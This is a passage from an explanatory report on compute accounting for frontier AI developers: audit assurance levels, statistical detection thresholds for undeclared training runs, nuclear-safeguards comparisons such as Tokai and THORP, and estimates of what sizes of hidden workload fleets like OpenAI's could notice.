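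At Level 2, auditors receive compute allocation records, yet Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things this level cannot detect. Finding such runs requires comparing those records with capacity. Auditors at this level also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest.

The materiality threshold appears at level 3, where an auditor could conclude from compute accounting that there were no undisclosed runs above "the agreed threshold". The example gives no number, so the parties would need to agree on one. They couldn't base it only on the size of run that worries them, because the auditor could honestly sign the statement only if the records were precise enough to reveal a run of that size. Even then, a very sceptical outsider who expected the company to exploit any gap wouldn't rely on level 3 where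 the stakes were very high.

An insider might misuse an unreleased model just by running it, without training anything. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect relatively small hidden inference jobs only at level 4, which they describe as strong enough for a treaty between rival states. This level would involve several audit teams that share no tools or staff, and rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted compute. That is a lot to ask of a company that only wants to know what its employees are doing, but such a company could adopt individual measures, such as tamper-evident logs, without the rest.

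### Are the higher levels feasible yet?

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. They gave uncertain dates for both, assuming that significant investment would begin soon. They also warned that compute accounting is technically challenging, and that auditors at the lower levels would probably have to trust claims about compute.

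The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an earlier assessment, sounds more optimistic. It includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify today or in the near future. The two views may be compatible, because confirming that a developer has 100,000 chips and assigns about half of them to training is much easier than confirming that none of them ran a small secret job last month.

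Events since January have done more for auditing in general than for compute accounting. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. That protects a test from the company being tested, but it doesn't help an auditor establish what the company's chips did. MINT Research adds that auditors' access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation, and that the governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, a bill supported by Miles Brundage's organisation, AVERI. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI isn't trying to become the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits. A legal right to see records would help with level 3, but somebody still has to build reliable logs.

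### Auditors inside the company

A developer can set up its own internal audit team without waiting for outside auditors. Most large listed companies have such a team, which examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers extended beyond particular models and security certificates to how a whole company manages its risks. External checks largely did not cover the internal use of models before release.

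They divide possible audits into those of models, the technical systems around models, and the company's governance. Reconciling compute would fit best under technical systems, where their examples include logging and control over access to unreleased models. They rate such audits as medium in cost and in disruption to new releases. The findings also stay valid longer than those about a model's behaviour, because logging systems change more slowly than models.

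Internal auditors could make a materiality threshold more useful than an annual outside audit could. Gomez and colleagues discuss audit schedules from annual to continuous. An internal team that reconciled compute weekly could ask a researcher about an unlabelled job while the researcher still remembered it. The team could also follow up a small discrepancy on a server holding an unreleased model without first arguing that the amount was material to anyone outside.

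The main difficulty with an in-house team is independence, because its members depend on the company for their careers, though they know the systems and keep sensitive information within the company. Outside specialists are more independent, but using them gives more people access to secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with an internal head of audit who brings in outsiders for particular tasks. Reporting to the board helps when the suspect is an ordinary employee or even a senior executive, but it helps much less in a company whose founder dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues note that Jonas Schuett, in a 2024 proposal for internal audit, had already raised the problem of preserving independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

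## How does measurement error set the smallest discrepancy that can be found?

The 3,000-chip pool's residual changes from one accounting period to the next even when everyone declares everything. For example, a meter may drift, a handover between two teams may go unrecorded for 20 minutes, or someone may run a debugging program outside the scheduler. An auditor can detect undeclared work only if it stands out from this ordinary variation, even if the board considers smaller amounts material.

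### From sigma to a detection threshold

Suppose the developer has reconciled the pool for a year in which nothing was wrong. The residual averaged 4,000 chip-hours per 100-hour period, with a standard deviation (σ, or sigma) of 1,500. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two sigma of the average, between 1,000 and 7,000 chip-hours.

The auditor needs a limit above which a residual triggers an investigation. Any useful limit will cause some false alarms, so suppose the auditor accepts them in 5% of innocent periods. On a bell curve, 5% of values are more than 1.645 sigma above the average. The limit is therefore 4,000 + 1.645 × 1,500, or about 6,470 chip-hours.

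Now suppose somebody runs an undeclared job of 2,470 chip-hours, exactly the distance from the average to the limit. The residual will still vary, but around 6,470 instead of 4,000. Half the time it will be above the limit and half the time below, so the auditor will miss half of such jobs. To catch 95% of them, the job must push the average another 1.645 sigma past the limit:

detection threshold = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

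For the pool, that is about 4,930 chip-hours. The same limit would also catch smaller jobs some of the time, with a 64% chance for a job of 3,000 chip-hours and a 16% chance for one of 1,000.

A year has about 88 periods of 100 hours, so a 5% false alarm rate per period would produce about four false alarms a year. The auditor can reduce false alarms by raising the limit, but will then miss larger jobs.

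| Chance of a false alarm per period | False alarms | Investigate if the residual exceeds | Smallest job caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 a year | 6,470 | 4,930 |
| 1% | 0.9 a year | 7,490 | 5,960 |
| 0.1% | One every 11 years | 8,640 | 7,100 |

The choice also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. If one period a year contains undeclared work at the detection threshold, about 18% of alarms will be real with the 5% setting, compared with 92% with the 0.1% setting.

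Nuclear inspectors have argued for decades about how many false alarms to accept. In 1977, an advisory group proposed numerical goals to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the group's figures as a 90–95% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Lyman thinks the agency should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions. The IAEA has instead moved towards fewer false alarms, and its current glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable rate.

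A false alarm between states can cause a diplomatic incident. Inside a company, it may take up an engineer's afternoon, so a 5% false-alarm rate seems reasonable as long as an alarm leads to a question rather than an accusation.

### Where sigma comes from

The residual's uncertainty combines the errors in the figures behind it. Assume that the typical error is 1,000 chip-hours for metered capacity, 1,000 for idle time and 500 for known losses. They add up to 2,500, but the residual would be wrong by that much only if all three pushed it in the same direction at once. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent, so the correct method is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

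σ = √(1,000² + 1,000² + 500²) = 1,500

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest ones contribute most of the total. A perfect record of crashed jobs would reduce sigma only to 1,414 and the detection threshold to about 4,650. Halving the error in the idle-time figures would reduce sigma to 1,225 and the threshold to about 4,030. The developer should therefore improve its idle-time figures before it spends money on a better record of crashed jobs.

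A calculation like this can easily omit a source of error. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, distinguishes "bottom-up" estimates, which combine the known errors at each step, from "top-down" estimates, which use the variation in actual results. For one method of measuring uranium by its gamma rays, bottom-up estimates of the random error ranged from under 0.5% to about 1%, while top-down estimates for drums of uranium oxide were 2–4%. If the standard deviation of the pool's residuals turned out to be 3,000 instead of the calculated 1,500, the developer would have missed a source of error, and its real detection threshold would be almost 9,900.

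The calculation also assumes that the residual follows a bell curve. Burr and colleagues justify this for nuclear plants by noting that a balance combines many separate measurements, and they report that alarm limits there are usually two to three sigma. Compute residuals may fit the curve less well. A single unrecorded 53-hour repair, as long as the longest in Lablup's study, could add thousands of chip-hours to the residual. Rare large errors matter most when the limit is set to allow few false alarms, so a developer that expects one false alarm in 11 years may well get several.

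### Errors that don't cancel

The square-root rule works only for independent errors. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which varies in both directions and whose average tends to shrink as measurements accumulate, from systematic error, or bias, which stays the same when the measurement is repeated.

Suppose the developer reconciles the pool monthly instead. A month contains about 7.3 periods of 100 hours, so its random error is 1,500 × √7.3, or roughly 4,000 chip-hours. The chip inventory is also wrong by five or six chips, which adds or subtracts about 4,000 chip-hours every month, but nobody knows whether it lists too many or too few.

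| Source of error | One month | Twelve months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 4,000 | 13,900 | 3.5 times |
| Wrong inventory | 4,000 | 48,000 | 12 times |
| Both together | 5,700 | 50,000 | 8.8 times |

Over 12 months, random errors grow by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, while the inventory error grows twelvefold because the same error recurs every month. An auditor who treated all the monthly errors as independent would calculate a yearly sigma of 19,600 chip-hours and a detection threshold of about 64,000, when the true threshold would be about 164,000.

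A longer period reduces the random error from 0.18% to 0.05% of capacity, but the bias remains at 0.18% of capacity. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore soon stops helping.

Measuring a constant bias directly is safer than comparing each month with the pool's own past average. The comparison cancels the bias, but it also cancels any undeclared work that was already running steadily when the developer calculated the average. Nuclear laboratories measure bias by testing a standard, a sample whose contents they already know. A developer could count its chips by hand, or run a test job of exactly 5,000 chip-hours, leave it out of declared use and check whether the residual rises by 5,000.

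### One large job or twelve small ones

The IAEA distinguishes between *abrupt* and *protracted* diversion of nuclear material, and the difference also matters for compute. Abrupt diversion is the removal of a large amount in a single action, while protracted diversion is the removal of small amounts that add up to a large one over an accounting period.

Suppose undeclared work uses 48,000 chip-hours of the pool in a year, and the developer has already corrected its inventory. The auditor could test each month separately or test the year's total. For a fair comparison, both tests below have a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

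| Pattern of undeclared work | Chance that a monthly test finds it | Chance that a test of the yearly total finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 chip-hours in one month | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 4,000 chip-hours every month | 47% | 97% |

The yearly total detects either pattern equally well because it ignores timing. But the auditor has to wait until the end of the year for the result, and a remaining bias of five or six chips in the inventory would reduce the chance of detection from 97% to about 25%.

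A *cumulative test* avoids the wait by keeping a running total. In a common version called CUSUM, the total starts at zero and never falls below it. The auditor takes each month's excess over the average residual, subtracts a fixed allowance so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and adds the result to the total. With an allowance of 2,000 chip-hours, excesses of 6,000, −1,000 and 9,000 would give running totals of 4,000, 1,000 and 8,000.

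If the alarm limit for the running total is 16,000 chip-hours, false alarms should occur about once in 28 years. Undeclared work of 4,000 chip-hours a month would trigger an alarm after about eight months on average, by which time it would have used more than 30,000 chip-hours. A cumulative test can therefore still be slow when the amount of undeclared work each month is small.

### What nuclear accountants can detect

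Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem since long before anyone worried about chips. At a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract its plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into weapons. Inspectors want to know whether any has gone missing, so they compare the plant's books with what is physically there. The difference is *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

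MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − measured final stock

If a plant starts with 600 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 700 kg left. If it measures 690 kg, the MUF is 10 kg. The MUF can also be negative. CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* reports that the 2005 accounts for the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan showed 0.6 kg more plutonium than there should have been. A compute residual can also be negative, for instance if the developer counts some jobs twice.

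The IAEA compares such discrepancies with a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture.

The agency expects the uncertainty of a material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant to be 1%, based on operating experience in the 1970s. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, sigma is therefore 80 kg, and the 3.29-sigma formula gives a detection threshold of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. To detect a loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) with the same reliability, the plant would need a sigma of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

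Lyman reports a similar estimate by Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, for the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Miller calculated in 1990 that a diverter would have to take 246 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing. A measured shortfall of half as much, 123 kg, would already exceed the alarm limit. Lyman is therefore slightly too pessimistic in interpreting 246 kg as the amount that must go missing before anyone could conclude with 95% confidence that a diversion had occurred.

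For a time, the IAEA also had a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could realistically detect. Lyman says this goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. Removing it could be seen as tightening standards, but Lyman suggests that it also hid an embarrassing weakness. Measurement alone still couldn't meet the remaining 8 kg goal at large plants. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) argued that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

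### Tokai: 206 kg, then 59

In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the plutonium extracted at Tokai since 1977 was 206 kg short, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was the difference between the amount of plutonium calculated to be in the incoming fuel and the amount the plant measured. It was nearly 3% of the total, or about 8 kg a year on average.

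Nine weeks later, the government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman breaks down the other 147 kg: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into another element and 12 kg was stuck to pieces of the fuel's metal casing. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA confirmed that past measurements had been wrong but remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

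In the terms of the compute identity, most of the discrepancy was known losses that the original accounts had left out. This explanation is plausible, but it came after 25 years and left 59 kg unexplained, which is still seven significant quantities.

At a fuel factory in the same town, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, and the operator believed that plutonium powder had stuck to the equipment. Lyman explains that the instrument for measuring this powder was uncertain by about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was there, the error was around 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. An innocent explanation for a compute residual needs measuring too. For example, a developer can't attribute 3,000 chip-hours to debugging unless someone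 knows how much debugging took place.

### THORP: an alarm that nobody believed

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, had a real loss when a pipe began to leak around July 2004 and broke badly the following January. By the time staff found the leak on 20 April 2005, about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had collected on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The fuel contained around 160 kg of plutonium, according to the regulator's report as summarised in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Early estimates were 190 kg.

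Nuclear Engineering International, drawing on the operator's own inquiry, reports that the plant processed fuel in batches called campaigns and compared the material entering with the material recovered. The operator normally expected the two amounts to differ by no more than 0.45% either way.

| Date | What the accounts showed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | A difference of 0.59% | None; it didn't seem significant |
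| 17 March 2005 | 3% for the next campaign, confirmed by an independent check | Staff suspected a calculation error, and work continued |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final figures of 3.9% and 9% for two campaigns | Staff requested a camera inspection |
| 19–20 April 2005 | Calculations had confirmed a loss of about 19 tonnes of uranium | The plant shut down and staff found the leak |

The 3% result was more than six times the normal margin, so by then the measurements were precise enough to show the loss. Everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed that such a large loss had to be a paperwork mistake rather than a leak. A sample from the cell floor had also contained uranium in August 2004, but a computer link was down, and nobody entered the faxed result until the leak was discovered.

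Accounting still did better than the plant's safety instruments, several of which were faulty. But the formula's 95% detection rate is only the chance that a figure exceeds a limit, and someone must then act on it.

### How chip-hours differ from plutonium

After finding the leak, workers at THORP pumped the liquid back into the plant. The IAEA can respond to a doubtful balance by measuring a plant's whole stock again, though this is slow and expensive. Used chip-hours can't be recovered, and if a developer's meter fails overnight, there is no stock of them to measure the next morning.

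Chips are much easier to account for than a radioactive solution. The IAEA distinguishes facilities that handle bulk material, such as liquids and powders, from those that handle only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal for bulk material, but for items MUF should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake.

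Chip-hours can be counted almost like discrete items if the logs are complete and automatic. Over 100 hours, the imaginary pool has 300,000 chip-hours, and software can assign each one to a job, a repair or idle time. A good enough log would leave a residual near zero, so even a small discrepancy would need an explanation. The pool falls short of this, with a sigma of 1,500 chip-hours, or 0.5% of capacity. The IAEA expects the same percentage error from factories that make plutonium fuel.

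Automatic logs also let the developer balance its accounts every hour, whereas reprocessing plants normally take a full physical inventory once a year. An undeclared job that uses 500 chips for ten hours consumes 5,000 chip-hours, which is only about 3.3 sigma over the whole 100-hour period. If the pool's errors are independent from one hour to the next, sigma is 150 chip-hours for a single hour and about 470 for ten, so the same job is more than ten sigma over the ten hours when it ran. Hourly accounts give no such improvement if the job runs on 50 chips for all 100 hours, because it is then still about 3.3 sigma.

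An inspector who can't trust the logs is in a position more like a nuclear inspector's. Baker and colleagues describe estimating operations from electricity by multiplying the chips' power use by their energy efficiency, which varies with the type of work, the temperature and the wear on the chip. A few ordinary meters can measure the power use of a whole data centre, but the inspector must then subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring each chip separately is more precise but may require changes to the server's design.

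Inspectors' cautious assumptions also create bias. An inspector who always assumes 50% utilisation when the true figure is 40% makes an error in the same direction every month, so a longer record won't reduce the percentage error.

### Why count compute and not something else?

Baker and colleagues compare compute with other resources that AI developers need, based on the size of each resource's physical footprint and how specialised it is. Specialisation matters because inspectors can check a specialised resource without looking into unrelated activities.

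| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | No | Varies |

Compute is the only resource that does well on both. An algorithm may be just as specialised, but it fits on a memory stick. Electricity is the closest alternative, but for a company it is more useful for checking the chip count than for replacing it.

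The comparison shows that counting compute makes sense, but not how precisely anyone can do it. Plutonium is also specialised, yet inspectors at a large plant still can't reliably detect a loss of 8 kg.

### What to do with an ambiguous residual

Suppose the pool's residual is 7,000 chip-hours. It exceeds the 5% limit, but most alarms at that setting may be false. Baker and colleagues suggest five responses to ambiguous findings, ordered from least to most severe. They wrote these for agreements between states, but most suit a company too.

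The mildest response is a request for clarification. Some arms-control treaties have had a permanent commission for this purpose, so that a party can raise a question without starting with an accusation. A developer could ask the teams that used the pool whether they forgot to label anything.

If that fails, the inspector can look more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample of jobs or chips. In the pool, an auditor could break the residual down by hour and server, because an excess spread evenly over every server probably has a different cause from one confined to 64 chips on a Saturday night.

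More intrusive checks come next, such as letting people read code or records that previously only automatic tools could examine. Baker and colleagues would start with the inspected organisation's own relevant employees, who already know most of the secrets.

In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that some or all of the chips stop during the investigation. Stopping the pool for one day would lose 72,000 chip-hours, about ten times the residual. That makes sense only if the developer has another reason to suspect something dangerous, and even then stopping a few servers may be enough.

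The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability, to deter anyone from committing a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. This is hard to justify inside a company, where the penalty might fall on an employee whose only connection to the residual is having used the pool that week. A cumulative test of the residuals is fairer because it strengthens the evidence before anyone is blamed.

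A deadline for each step would also help. Lyman complains that the IAEA's reluctance to escalate has left discrepancies unresolved for years or even decades. At THORP, more than a month passed between the 3% result and the discovery of the leak. A developer could decide in advance that someone outside the team that runs the cluster will take over the investigation if nobody has explained an alarm within, say, three working days.

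## What size of undeclared workload could a frontier developer notice?

The 3,000-chip pool is tiny compared with a frontier developer's fleet. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and even 1% of that is 17,400. The size of workload that OpenAI could notice depends on how accurate its compute accounts are. No developer seems to have published an error figure for its accounts, so it makes sense to try several.

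### One month of OpenAI's chips

A month has about 730 hours, so 1.74 million H100-equivalents can supply 1.27 billion chip-hours. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 1% of capacity, or 12.7 million chip-hours. For a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the detection threshold is 3.29 times that, or 41.8 million chip-hours.

The table repeats this for three values of sigma and for both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet, 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

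| Assumed sigma | Threshold, 1.25 million chips | Threshold, 1.74 million chips | Threshold, 2.19 million chips | Central threshold in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 million chip-hours | 418 million | 526 million | 6 × 10^26 |
| 1% | 30 million | 41.8 million | 52.6 million | 6 × 10^25 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 4.2 million | 5.3 million | 6 × 10^24 |

OpenAI knows how many chips it rents, so the spread between the three middle columns is a problem only for outsiders. Sigma affects the threshold far more. The threshold changes by a factor of 1.75 from one end of Epoch AI's interval to the other, but by a factor of ten from each row of the table to the next.

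The last column assumes 40% utilisation and a 16-bit number format. Many developers now train partly in 8-bit formats, which store each number less precisely. An H100 is twice as fast in these formats, so at the same utilisation the 1% threshold would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

At $2 per chip-hour, 41.8 million chip-hours would cost $84 million to rent. Anthropic's compute spending gives a similar figure. Forlini reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, which is about $1.9 billion a month. If its accounts also had a sigma of 1%, undeclared work would have to cost about $61 million a month before the company could expect to notice it.

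### How accurate could the accounts be?

All three sigmas are assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The 10% figure is roughly what a well-informed outsider might achieve. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that its 90% intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of many simulated estimates. On a bell curve those percentiles are 3.29 sigma apart, which is also the detection threshold, so an outsider can use the width of the interval as the threshold. The medians and intervals used for the next table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

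| Developer | Fleet at end of 2025, H100-equivalents | Outsider's sigma | Outsider's monthly threshold, chip-hours | Developer's own threshold if its sigma is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 16% | 682 million | 42 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 30% | 1,125 million | 38 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 22% | 639 million | 29 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 31% | 753 million | 24 million |
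| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 7% | 109 million | 15 million |

For Google DeepMind, the outsider's threshold is almost as large as the whole fleet's monthly capacity. These figures also understate the outsider's thresholds, because they cover only uncertainty about capacity. Finding undeclared work also requires figures for declared use, which have their own errors.

Epoch AI's second method for estimating OpenAI's compute starts from reported spending on cloud computing instead of electrical power. The two methods give similar estimates for the end of 2025, 1.64 million and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, but for the end of 2024 they give 506,000 and 384,000, a difference of about a third. An outsider who used only one method wouldn't know whether the other would give a similar estimate for that year.

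A sigma of 1% seems reasonable for a developer with good invoices and scheduler logs, though the evidence is indirect. Nuclear inspectors expect that level of error at a reprocessing plant. On a run like Llama 3's, failures alone could introduce an error of anywhere from 0.16% to many percent, depending on the records. A developer with ordinary records probably falls between those extremes.

Mixed hardware makes 1% harder to reach. Forlini reports that Anthropic runs its work on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds, and uses its own software to assign work to them. Each supplier may have its own rules for when a chip counts as available. Converting everything into H100-equivalents can also introduce errors, since Epoch AI counts one Nvidia GB200 as 2.53 H100s and one Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66. If an inventory listed 1,000 GB200s as H100s, it would understate monthly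 capacity by 1.1 million chip-hours. A developer can avoid this by reconciling each type of chip separately and converting only the residuals.

To reach a sigma of 0.1%, the developer would have to know its available capacity to within about 1,740 chips at all times. That may be achievable in a finished data centre, where software can account for every chip-hour. It is much harder while the fleet is growing. OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 113,000 a month on average. If its inventory recorded each new chip one day late, that delay alone would cause an error of 2.7 million chip-hours a month, or 0.2% of capacity.

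Developers may provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three measurements that the company wants to share with the public. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. These evaluators would be well placed to estimate the error in the allocation figures.

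### How large are real training runs?

Some developers have published the chip-hours behind their models, and for others it is possible to work backwards from FLOP.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B, the released version of its largest 2024 model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. That is more than the 21.2 million in the 54 days for which Meta described its interruptions, because those days were only part of the training. The larger figure can be checked with a standard rule:

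training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Doing that in 30.84 million H100-hours implies an average utilisation of 35%, which is consistent with the roughly 40% Meta reported while the run was going well.

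DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its main model of late 2024, gives a figure of about 2.8 million H800-hours for training. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same speed in these number formats, so H800-hours and H100-hours are directly comparable. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in Nature in 2025, reports 147,000 H800-hours for this work. That total includes 101,000 hours for an experimental version called R1-Zero, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, although it is sometimes given as the figure for R1's reinforcement learning alone.

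There is less evidence for current models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which is 86 to 396 million chip-hours.

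The last workload in the table is a small fine-tune of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 novels. It needs 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule above, which takes 171 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Small jobs often run less efficiently, and at 21% utilisation this one would take 320 chip-hours, the same as the employee's fine-tuning job in the discussion of materiality.

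| Workload | Chip-hours | Share of OpenAI's fleet for one month | Chance of an alarm if sigma is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 351 million | 28% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million | 7–31% | Over 99.9% |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 5.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 2.4% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 0.2% | 8% |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | 0.01% | 5.1% |
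| Small fine-tune | 171 | 0.00001% | 5% |

The chip-hours for Grok 4 and the 10^26 FLOP run assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The final column assumes that all the work took place in a single month. A month with no undeclared work has a 5% chance of an alarm, so the test is uninformative for the last two rows.

The DeepSeek-V3 row should worry anyone who hopes to rely on fleet totals. V3 was a strong model when it appeared, and its whole training would fit under the threshold even with a sigma of 0.1%. To catch a run of that size 95% of the time, OpenAI would need a sigma of about 0.07%. To catch the work that turned V3 into R1 equally often, it would need a sigma of 0.0035%, or an error of about 60 chips in a fleet of 1.74 million.

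backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for most proposals to have governments verify AI agreements by monitoring compute, because it suggests that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about AI compute, points out in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers *most* Claude models, so Anthropic's largest could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* puts the biggest models of 2026 at around 10^27 FLOP.

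Nesov's correction is fair, but the difficulty remains. The statement includes models that pushed the frontier of capabilities, and Anthropic adds that many used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours instead of 70 million, which lowers its chance of causing an alarm in the table to 87%. A model that used half as much compute would go unnoticed more than half the time.

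### Runs that take longer than a month

Few developers would finish a large run in a month. A run of 70 million chip-hours would need about 96,000 chips to finish that quickly. Over three months, it would need about 32,000 chips and add 23 million chip-hours to each month's residual, which is below the threshold of 41.8 million.

The auditor can add the three months together, but how much that helps depends on the kind of error in the accounts. If errors are independent from month to month, sigma for the quarter is 22 million chip-hours and the run has a 94% chance of triggering an alarm. If the error is a constant bias, such as a wrong inventory, sigma is 38 million and the chance is 58%, the same as in a single month's test, so the auditor gains nothing by waiting.

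GPT-4.5 is a useful real example because Epoch AI estimated its chips and dates directly, so the estimate of its chip-hours doesn't depend on utilisation. The run would have used 29 million chip-hours a month with 40,000 H100s, or 73 million with 100,000. In OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, an undeclared run of the smaller size would have about a 74% chance of triggering an alarm in any given month, and one of the larger size would almost certainly trigger one.

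Colleagues might report an undeclared workload before statistical checks detect it. The 1% threshold corresponds to about 57,000 chips running for a whole month, and researchers waiting for chips tend to notice when that many are unavailable.

### What a pool of 1,000 chips would show

The same arithmetic gives a much lower threshold for a single team. A pool of 1,000 chips supplies 730,000 chip-hours a month, so a sigma of 1% is 7,300 chip-hours and the detection threshold is about 24,000. This is 1,740 times smaller than the threshold for OpenAI's fleet, because the threshold scales with the size of the pool.

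The work that turned V3 into R1 would take up a fifth of this pool's month and would almost certainly raise an alarm. The small fine-tune still wouldn't, even with a sigma of 0.1%, because the pool's threshold would then be 2,400 chip-hours, 14 times the fine-tune's size. To detect its 171 chip-hours with an error of 1%, the auditor would need separate accounts for about every seven chips, which is roughly one server.

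Dividing the whole fleet into such pools increases the number of false alarms. With 1,740 pools and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an auditor could expect 87 false alarms a month. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the fleet at 5%, the auditor would have to raise each pool's limit from 1.645 to about 4.02 sigma above average. The smallest job the auditor would catch 95% of the time would then rise from 24,000 to about 41,400 chip-hours, which is still only a thousandth of the fleet's 41.8 million.

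If the pools' errors were independent, they would mostly cancel across the fleet. Errors of 7,300 chip-hours in each of 1,740 pools would give the fleet a sigma of about 305,000 chip-hours, or 0.024% of its capacity, and a threshold of 1 million chip-hours. If a fleet with pools this accurate still has a sigma of 1%, many of its pools must share errors, such as those caused by a faulty rule for counting idle time or a supplier that reports repairs late.

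Separate accounts also help with errors shared by every pool. If a bad idle-time rule adds 2 percentage points to every pool's residual, the auditor can cancel out the error by comparing each pool with the average of the others. A pool with a 7% residual would still stand out. The auditor can compare the fleet total only with past totals.

These gains depend on knowing which chips belonged to which pool. If a developer's teams lend each other chips freely, a 1% standard may be harder to meet for one team than for the whole fleet.

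### The same percentage of a larger fleet

If the percentage error stays fixed, the smallest undeclared workload a developer could detect grows with its fleet, as a percentage materiality threshold does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 17 times as many two years later.

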